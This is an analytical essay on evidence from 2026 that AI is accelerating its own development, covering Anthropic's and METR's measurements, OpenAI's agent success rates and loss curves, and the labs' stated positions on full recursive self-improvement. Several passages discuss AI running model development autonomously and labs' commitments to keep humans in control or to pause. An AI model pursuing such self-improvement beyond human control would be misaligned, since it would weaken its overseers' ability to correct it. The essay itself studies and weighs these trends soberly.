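While Recursive was building Flint, Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing measurements of how much AI was contributing to their own research. The reported increases range from 17% to 45-fold, depending on whether the labs measured improvements in the finished models, hours of work by AI agents or lines of code.

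### How much research Claude does at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, divides model building into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training runs, and research, which means choosing experiments and interpreting the results. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic called this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and ignores quality. According to Infobae, Anthropic said in an October securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

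Anthropic's tests of research ability are more informative. The company gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The 52-fold figure depends on how inefficient the starting program is, so it does not mean Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast.

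In another test, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic's scale runs from 0%, where the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor, to 100%, where it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, and Recursive's June records might not either.

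Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement, using 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared Claude's suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026. With 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The test also favours Claude because it includes only poor human choices. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

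In September Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its model research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise it, according to *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press article in Fortune. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If Claude did that 26% without taking any of the researchers' time and didn't help with the rest, the researchers would finish their work about 1.35 times as fast. In practice Claude also helps with much of the rest, but supervising it takes time.

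*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested models on choosing experiments, a skill that had looked like one of the more secure human advantages. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, each model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for all of them. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

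This matters for the feedback models discussed earlier, in which a shortage of compute for experiments can stop the loop from accelerating. A researcher who learns the same amount from fewer experiments effectively has more compute. But the experts and the AI models were all given their tasks, so TasteVal provides little evidence about who would choose the better research problem, which is the choice GV wants to automate.

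### METR's assessment: twice the earlier pace

Anthropic also let an outside organisation, METR, examine whether its models were improving faster. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Its researchers had worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute figures and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews with key staff.

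METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

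METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about that figure. If the old rate is 1 and the new rate is 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without it, Anthropic would have been improving at about 1.18 times the old rate, so AI's extra help made progress about 1.6 times as fast.

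This is the best public evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, and it fits the idea of self-improvement as an accelerator. But AI helped mainly by assisting Anthropic's researchers. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, METR's view was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR did see signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

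The 1.9 figure is also an average over about a year, so it does not show whether the pace is still increasing or rose once and then held steady. METR found no sign of a major obstacle to progress in the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, compute or data. However, it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment.

METR's result and Epoch AI's index, whose growth had not clearly sped up by September, can both be right because they cover different models. Epoch AI tracks many companies' released models, while METR included three still-unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* An earlier estimate by Anthropic, without the newest models, had put the acceleration at 1.7. In *AI R&D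 Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the released models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in pace, but that the unreleased ones rule this out. If he is right, the acceleration began before the public could see it.

METR gave two reasons the figure could be too high. The index consists of tasks whose results are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

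The larger problem is that outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed more than half of what METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the removals, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. METR's published judgement therefore requires more trust than an ordinary scientific result, although METR accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates.

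Anthropic's public risk report in August had been more cautious. According to Benzinga (2026), the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, but had become less confident of this. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that METR also read a private version of the report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

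### Did OpenAI reach its September 2026 goal?

On 6 September, OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the goal of an automated research intern "according to our measurements". The announcement relies on OpenAI's own definition and data, without an outside assessment like METR's. OpenAI also reported "strong progress" towards the automated AI researcher planned for March 2028.

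OpenAI's evidence concerned its researchers' daily work. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work, whereas until June agents had worked less in total than people. The number of experiments per researcher was at a record high, but OpenAI noted that it also had much more compute than in 2025. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

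In the six months before the announcement, over half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI can reasonably call such a system an intern, since human interns need help too. But its headline success rates are for tasks that take less than one working day, so they only weakly support its claim that the system can do work that would take a researcher days.

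OpenAI added success rates without human help in a follow-up on 18 November, also called *Research acceleration*:

| Estimated human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The improvement is large for seven months, but the tasks varied from month to month because OpenAI measured the agents on work that researchers chose to delegate. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person. Researchers may have learned which tasks suit agents, which would raise the success rate even if the model stayed the same. They may also have started to delegate harder work, which would hide some of the models' improvement.

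Success also depended heavily on the type of task. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. They succeeded in 29% of tasks that involved building environments to train and evaluate models, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Building training environments, one of Clune's three targets from 2019, was therefore among the agents' weakest areas.

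OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they named as central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the report, some pretraining ideas had developed in conversation with Codex. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that one researcher credited Codex with key insights, while another said the main idea was human but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas for both models.

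A few people recall that Codex went from implementing pretraining ideas to helping shape some of them within about two months. Shaping ideas is the human contribution that matters most to GV's thesis. The change was small, and it happened with a general coding agent rather than a system designed for open-ended search.

### More code and more tasks, but how much more progress?

Activity at OpenAI and Anthropic grew much more than their models' rate of improvement. For each OpenAI researcher, agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per day in October, 11 times as much as in May. Using its internal version of Epoch AI's index, OpenAI estimated that frontier models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. Some of that difference may come from the different versions of the index. At Anthropic, code per engineer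 rose 45-fold while the models' rate of improvement roughly doubled.

In a July note on Anthropic, METR (2026) offered several explanations for why the amount of code can rise faster than its value. AI may use more than twice as much code as a person to do the same thing. It can also make people more than 20 times as fast at writing low-stakes code that they would never have written before, and that code may be worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. Suppose an engineer goes from writing 100 lines of ordinary code a day to producing 150, plus 650 lines of low-stakes scripts worth a tenth as much per line. The engineer now produces eight times as much code, but it is worth only 2.15 times as much.

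People's estimates of their own speed have a similar weakness. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's employees reported that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for an earlier model. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into them, and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company equally.

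A different OpenAI survey gives a more useful estimate, because 101 research staff said what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If research effort is a weighted product of people and compute, as in Ho and Whitfill's intermediate case, and both losses would reduce it equally, then people have a weight of about 41% and compute 59%. These weights are fairly close to Ho and Whitfill's one-third and two-thirds.

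With those weights, losing 40% of the people reduces research effort by about 19%, since 0.6^0.41 is 0.81. A team that would accept this loss to keep its agents must think the agents raise its effort by about 23%. Answers to a hypothetical question are only rough evidence, and a team can cope with a three-month loss of staff more easily than a permanent one. Even so, the 23% estimate is far closer to the 17% difference in the index than to the 11-fold increase in agents' working time.

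An agent can complete many tasks without advancing a research project if the project also depends on tasks it fails. Suppose a project requires an agent to write code for serving a model, launch a training run and monitor it. At OpenAI's success rates, and if the three steps are independent, an agent would complete all of them without help in 7% of cases. Researchers can step in, but then their time limits the pace. Anthropic had already run into this problem when its engineers could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

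In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate how long a task AI can handle in real research, and that the gap is growing. METR measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success for Mythos Preview this spring. Months later, OpenAI's agents succeeded slightly less than 50% of the time on real research tasks of two to four hours.

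The comparison is inexact because the two figures concern different companies' models, and because a benchmark task comes with clear instructions and a fixed test of success, while a researcher's request may have neither. But recursive self-improvement has to work on these less defined requests. Naam's argument is a good reason to discount forecasts that extend the benchmark trend. It is a weaker reason to expect slow progress, because OpenAI's agents more than doubled their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks in seven months.

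Of these measurements, METR's estimate comes closest to testing GV's thesis, because it compares how fast the models improved before and after AI began doing much of the work. The code and task figures help explain how that acceleration could have happened, but they can't show how large it was.

### Google DeepMind's investment case

Google DeepMind's clearest public argument for self-improvement was financial. At the Agentic AI Summit in Berkeley in August, its chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, called RSI a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the AI industry's unprecedented capital spending, The Information reported. The site's reporter had heard researchers use the term since early 2023, but companies had started using it publicly only in the preceding weeks.

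GV and Sekhon, who belong to different parts of Alphabet, therefore used self-improvement to justify very different investments. GV argued that the industry needs it in addition to pretraining. Sekhon argued that it would make an enormous number of chips worth buying, an argument that favours a company as large as Google over Recursive.

Sekhon's remark is evidence of what Google DeepMind's leadership hopes for, but not of how close it is. It also means that much of the industry's spending could disappoint investors if self-improvement speeds up progress only briefly.

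### What the companies say about full RSI

Some companies use the term RSI for any contribution AI makes to improving models, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says it has achieved RSI in the stricter sense, where AI runs the process by itself.

In September, OpenAI said that it did not yet know how to reach full RSI safely, and that whether to proceed should depend on human control and democratic choices. In November it wrote that "our reporting should not be read as an intention to pursue full RSI". It still plans to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That plan is compatible with its statements if people continue to supervise the researcher and decide what to do with its results. But an automated researcher would supply most of what a fully autonomous loop needs, so OpenAI's restraint, more than a technical limit, would keep it from full RSI.

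Anthropic's position is similarly conditional. In June it wrote that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. On 12 September, while METR was examining the company's acceleration, Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which has invested in Recursive, disagreed.

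A slowdown is also harder to carry out than to support. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, chip use for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but work on other models used about 85% of the freed capacity. The restriction changed what OpenAI studied much more than how much computing it used for research.

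The table compares GV's thesis, as Recursive is carrying it out, with the three labs' approaches.

| | GV and Recursive | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | The capability of "50,000 PhDs", first in AI research and then in other sciences | An automated AI researcher that people supervise | Faster development of Claude, possibly leading to AI that builds its successor | Better algorithms for chips, data centres and models |
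| Method | Open-ended search that would choose its own targets and tests | Coding agents that carry out researchers' tasks | Coding agents, with teams of agents on some research problems | AlphaEvolve's search, which people direct through evaluators |
| Starting model | Existing language models, and since October its own small model, Flint | Its newest GPT models | Claude, including unreleased versions | Gemini |
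| Compute | $410 million AWS contract over several years | About $1.4 trillion committed over many years, for all uses | Details withheld from METR's public report | Google's own data centres and chips |
| Human role | Choose the product and benchmarks so far; much less under GV's plan | Set priorities, judge results, supply most central ideas | Set direction, review work, supervise | Define the problem and the evaluator |
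| Published evidence | Three records on small tests; Flint | Agents' success rates and use; an internal capability index | Share of code and research; METR's assessment | AlphaEvolve's savings in computing and training time |
| Dates | None in GV's post | Intern in September 2026, which OpenAI says it achieved; researcher in March 2028 | No target; Amodei's forecast of January 2027 to January 2028 | None in the AlphaEvolve announcements |
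| Stance on full RSI | The goal, with people able to interrupt it | Reporting signals no intention to pursue it; does not yet know how to do so safely | Would slow or pause if rivals verifiably did so | Part of the case for spending; supported Amodei's call to slow down |

### A small company against a loop that is already running

Recursive's best argument comes from what the labs have not automated. Agents at OpenAI spend little effort on high-level planning, and people still supplied nearly all the main ideas behind its latest models. If the hardest part of research is asking a question that nobody has thought of, making agents better at researchers' existing tasks may not help with it. Recursive is free to design its whole system around asking such questions.

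This freedom would be especially valuable in one future that Anthropic describes. *When AI builds itself* considers the possibility that its rising trends are really S-curves, and that more compute and data can't produce the judgement of a great researcher. Progress might then require a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer, the architecture that all current frontier models use. Anthropic considers this unlikely because none of the trends it measures has started to slow. But logistic growth shows little sign of slowing beforehand, so the steady trends are limited evidence that they will continue.

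In that future, a company that searches widely would have a real chance against rivals that had put most of their resources into the established method. Recursive has not yet shown that it searches widely. Its published discoveries improve familiar kinds of language models, and its competitors can test unfamiliar architectures too.

Recursive can also buy some of its rivals' progress. With access to Claude Opus 5.5, it could use the model that beat the experts in TasteVal, and a model that chooses experiments efficiently is especially useful to a lab with few chips. A small team can afford ordinary use of such agents. If 30 people each spent $2,400 a day at list prices, as OpenAI's median researcher did in October, the total would be about $26 million a year. At $23,000 each a day, the level of OpenAI's heaviest tenth of users, it would be about $250 million a year. At that rate, the team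 would spend the value of the whole AWS contract on agents in less than 20 months, before paying for any experiments.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't pay those list prices for their own models. Anthropic's researchers were already using the three unreleased models in METR's assessment, while Recursive had to work with what was on the market. A better model also speeds up its maker's work on the next one. GV said Recursive would close this loop. Anthropic runs a partial version of it, with people making many of the decisions.

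The labs' acceleration also makes it harder to catch up. Suppose Recursive is two years behind Anthropic, measured at the pace of progress before October 2025. If Anthropic continues at twice that pace and Recursive manages three times, Recursive catches up after two years. At 2.2 times, it would take ten years, and if Anthropic accelerates further, Recursive may never catch up. A new method would have to be much better than the labs' approach and stay ahead of anything they copied from it.

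The evidence so far favours the labs, partly because general-purpose models are improving at the ability that Recursive most needs to set itself apart. Claude got better at choosing next steps between November and April, and Codex started to contribute to pretraining ideas in the autumn. Recursive could respond by giving the Eureka Machine and an ordinary agent the same model, chips and broad area of research, letting each choose its own problems, and having outside researchers judge the results without knowing which system had produced them. If the Eureka Machine won by a wide margin, Recursive would have something that its larger rivals lacked.

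## November 2026: pretraining speeds up again

In May 2026, outsiders could hardly check GV's claim that pretraining needed a complement, because they saw only finished models, which combine the effects of pretraining and all later training. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported how well the company's models predict code after pretraining alone. By this measure, pretraining improved much faster in 2026 than in the previous three years.

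### How log-perplexity works

Pachocki's measure, log-perplexity, is another name for the loss in the scaling laws. Suppose a model reads a program and has to predict the line "return total / count" one token at a time:

| Actual next token | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| return | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| total | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| / | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| count | 0.9 | 0.11 |

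The average of the last column, 0.73, is the log-perplexity. The perplexity is e^0.73, or about 2.07, so the model was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. If a better model gave "total" a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.2, the log-perplexity would fall to 0.63.

### What OpenAI published

OpenAI measured 13 models on the same sample of code from its codebase, which it had kept out of their training. Pachocki's text gives rounded figures for a few of them. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, discussed others in a reply on 4 December. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, lists them with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

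| Model | Date | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 37.2% | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 40.3% | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40.5% | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 40.5% | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 41.6% | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 40.6% | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 46.7% | 176.4 |
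| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48.1% | – |

Pachocki linked these small differences to large changes in ability. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could use step-by-step reasoning productively. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what Pachocki called transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. The company had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, but "groundbreaking results" began when it upgraded to a model at about 0.76. Pachocki stressed that it had not been clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at those levels.

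Two days later, METR published Cotra and Denain's (2026) *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, which fits two straight lines to the loss data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out the unreleased model. 机器之心 reported that METR put the speed-up at about four to ten times.

The first line averages two very different periods. GPT-4 was already 0.08 below GPT-3.5, as much as the line falls in more than three and a half years. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2, which came almost three years after GPT-4, then differed little from it. The acceleration of 2026 therefore followed a near-standstill, and the sevenfold ratio reflects how slow the earlier period was as much as how fast the later one is.

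### Can the shape of the curve be trusted?

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to divide the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict. Suppose a file has 250 tokens and a model's loss is 0.90 per token, or 225 in total. If a new tokenizer divides the file into 230 tokens and the total stays the same, the loss per token rises to 0.98 even though the model is no worse.

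An uncorrected change of this kind would hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, making the years before 2026 look too flat and the sevenfold figure too high. It would not explain the fall in 2026. OpenAI could remove the doubt by reporting bits per byte, as Recursive did for NanoChat.

The sample of held-out code is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. Every model is tested on the same code, so an unusually easy or hard sample affects them all, and random variation is unlikely to produce a fall of more than 0.1. A more serious possibility is that the sample is unrepresentative. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible.

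The acceleration could be an artefact of testing the models on code. If OpenAI increased the share of code in its training data in 2026, its models would predict code better without improving as much at anything else. Pachocki considers the losses of GPT-2 and GPT-3 on code a poor guide to their general abilities because of their training data. Testing the models on a fixed sample of ordinary prose would show whether the acceleration was general.

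Until December, the data also came from only one company. Anthropic then published its own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), the shapes of the two curves can be compared, but their heights cannot, because each company uses its own data and units.

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
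| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

The loss on this curve fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview and by about 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the unreleased model. That is roughly twice as fast, a milder change than 机器之心 suggests when it describes the curve as much steeper in 2026. The later rate may be too high, because the other models are dated by their release, and a model exists for some time before it is released.

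Like OpenAI's data, Anthropic's therefore indicate that pretraining is still improving, but not that the improvement became seven times as fast. A doubling would be close to METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. With so few data points, the match could be a coincidence.

### What caused the acceleration

Pachocki attributes OpenAI's acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and "only in a smaller part to automation". He adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

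In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, gives an explanation of the bend that doesn't require AI to have helped OpenAI. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it had a new model, codenamed Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems with large runs, applied the improvements that had accumulated in the meantime, and then used chips it previously couldn't use well. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra are enough time for this, since outside estimates are that the largest training runs take three to four months.

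gw does not claim that this is certainly true, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out. It fits the near-standstill before 2026 and Pachocki's own explanation. It also predicts that the pace will drop once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas feedback from AI research should keep the pace high or raise it further. The released models cannot yet distinguish the two, because they cover only about nine months after the bend.

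Anthropic seems to have relied less on sheer size. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations of training compute, in many cases far less. That is under a tenth of what a continuation of GPT's old hundredfold pattern would have required in 2025. Kaplan says that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capability. METR, too, had ruled out compute as the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration. Other causes, such as new data or a research breakthrough, may have started it but can't explain why it has lasted, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

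Better data may matter more than better model designs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public datasets and training recipes from 2019 to 2025. Improved data made training 12 times as efficient, and improved models and recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The experiments used at most 10^19 operations, less than a millionth of a frontier run, and tested the models on fairly easy questions. If the result holds at larger scales, an AI that rewrites training code would be working on the smaller source of gains unless it also learned to select and produce data.

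The OpenAI data don't include how much compute each model used. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) asks for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. If the new models lie on the old scaling curve, OpenAI lowered the loss just by using more compute. If they lie below it, better methods or data account for the gap.

The compute needed to go from GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 on OpenAI's code to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 depends heavily on the loss floor, and Pachocki says OpenAI does not know where that is. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, ten times the compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor. If the same holds for OpenAI's code, the improvement would take roughly 3.5 times the compute with a floor of 0.3, but roughly 57 times with a floor of 0.65.

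### What this means for GV's first claim

Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and author, thinks OpenAI's figures confirm that pretraining is not plateauing. In 2025 he had argued that it was merely "boring", while reasoning training and scaffolds got the attention. In his view, pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets the model access that knowledge, and the scaffold lets the model apply it.

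He is right about 2026. In the years before, the loss of most OpenAI models stayed almost flat because OpenAI put its effort elsewhere, which is the second cause of a plateau that Christensen found in disk drives. Pretraining had not reached its limit, since GPT-4.5, the one much larger model of the period, had a clearly lower loss than its contemporaries.

GV's timing was reasonable given the models released by then. By Mowshowitz's reading of the chart, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, was about level in pretraining with GPT-4.5, released 14 months earlier. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 24 points higher than GPT-4.5 on Epoch AI's index. If the two had similar pretraining, nearly all of that gain came from other sources. An investor looking at OpenAI's products in May could reasonably have concluded that AI needed something besides pretraining.

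Most of the fall in OpenAI's loss came after GV's post. The fall weakens any suggestion that pretraining was nearly exhausted, but it does not refute the claim that pretraining benefits from a complementary method. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, yet o3 scored 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Three of Anthropic's Sonnet models also had almost identical losses but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

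The new mathematical results complicate GV's distinction between pretraining and "scientific discovery". They came from a model built on better pretraining, which suggests that pretraining contributed to the discoveries. But OpenAI has not published a comparison that holds later training constant, so later training may explain some of the improvement.

Capability has also accelerated much less than the loss. On OpenAI's own version of the index, recent progress was only about 17% faster than Epoch AI's earlier rate. METR also found no matching speed-up in the index, according to 机器之心. Pretraining may have taken over as the easy gains from reasoning training ran out, so total capability kept rising at nearly the same rate. Successive S-curves would then be adding up to steady growth, with pretraining, supposedly the old curve, providing the latest rise. Alternatively, a lower loss may take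 time to turn into higher scores, because developers first have to adapt their later training to the new models.

A lower loss does not guarantee better answers. Suppose one model always gives the right token a probability of 0.4 and a wrong one 0.5. Its loss is 0.92, but its first choice is never correct. Another model gives the right token 0.9 half of the time and 0.05 the other half. Its first choice is correct half of the time, although its loss is 1.55. Veličković (2026), of Google DeepMind, presents evidence that researchers should not blindly trust perplexity to choose between models. Perplexity is a better, though still indirect, guide to answer quality across several generations of one company's models.

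### Are pretraining and self-improvement independent?

OpenAI's figures are also evidence about whether GV's word "orthogonal" is accurate. Reasoning training was partly independent of pretraining, since it produced large gains for about two years while pretraining loss barely changed. Self-improving AI is different because it can also improve pretraining. If AI helped design OpenAI's latest models, the pretraining curve already includes some of the progress on GV's new curve.

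Automation could have contributed substantially even if it accounted for only "a smaller part" of the acceleration. The fitted rate rose by 0.134 a year. If automation accounted for a fifth of that, it would contribute 0.027 a year, more than the entire rate before 2026. Pachocki gives no percentage, so the one-fifth share is an illustration, not an estimate. METR's much higher figure of about 80% doesn't contradict his statement, because it concerns Anthropic and covers capability as a whole.

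Better pretraining also produces models that are better at research, which can help improve pretraining. Of the three readings of "orthogonal", this best fits the accelerator, in which self-improvement makes other curves rise faster. It fits the successor worst, because AI researchers are making pretraining more valuable instead of replacing it. GV's phrase about closing the loop implies the same connection, so the evidence undermines the word "orthogonal" more than the idea of self-improvement.

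If AI research mainly improves pretraining, the companies with the largest training budgets benefit most from each discovery, including any they copy from others. An idea that cuts the cost of pretraining by 20% saves $40 million on a $200 million run but only $2 million on a $10 million run. In that case, Recursive would have to sell its methods, keep them secret or obtain much more compute.

### How far the curves could still rise

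The data don't show how close pretraining is to its limit. OpenAI's unreleased model, at 0.732, is 0.432 above the floor if the floor is 0.3, but only 0.082 above it if the floor is 0.65. The recent pace fits either case. Pachocki expects the loss to fall more slowly near the floor, but also expects each small reduction to bring a larger gain in intelligence. If so, capability could keep growing even as the loss curve flattens.

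The limit of self-improvement is even harder to judge, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not published a data series that isolates AI's contribution to pretraining. METR's finding of no major obstacle at Anthropic covered only the next 12 months.

A future plateau might also be deliberate. Pachocki published the figures partly to propose common limits on loss that companies would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, and that they could easily make a model's loss look worse without making the finished product worse. Such a limit would make the curve less useful for testing claims like GV's.

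Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. Starting from the unreleased model's loss, OpenAI would reach 0.7 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four if the loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year. At the rate before 2026, reaching 0.7 would take about a year and a half, and reaching 0.68 would take more than two years.

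Pachocki also thinks that "as soon as 2027 we could conceivably see" a sudden series of fundamental advances in pretraining found with AI. He bases this on mathematics, where results suddenly arrived one after another, and on the history of deep learning, where researchers overlooked some simple ideas for years. An AI that can find what mathematicians have missed might also find what deep learning researchers have missed.

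The analogy is imperfect, as Pachocki partly acknowledges, because deep learning depends more on experiments. Testing a pretraining idea requires training runs, which take more compute than checking a formal proof. Simple ideas that also work at small scale could still arrive quickly, but those that help only at the frontier could not be tested until enough chips were available. Pachocki also doubts that alignment and monitoring will advance fast enough for companies to use the full potential acceleration, so loss might not fall as quickly as new ideas arrive.

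If he is right, researchers should be able to name important pretraining methods in 2027 that AI proposed first, which OpenAI's pretraining team could not do for GPT-6 Astra. The loss should also fall faster that year than growth in compute and staff can explain. Outsiders can check this only if the companies publish their compute and staff figures alongside the loss.
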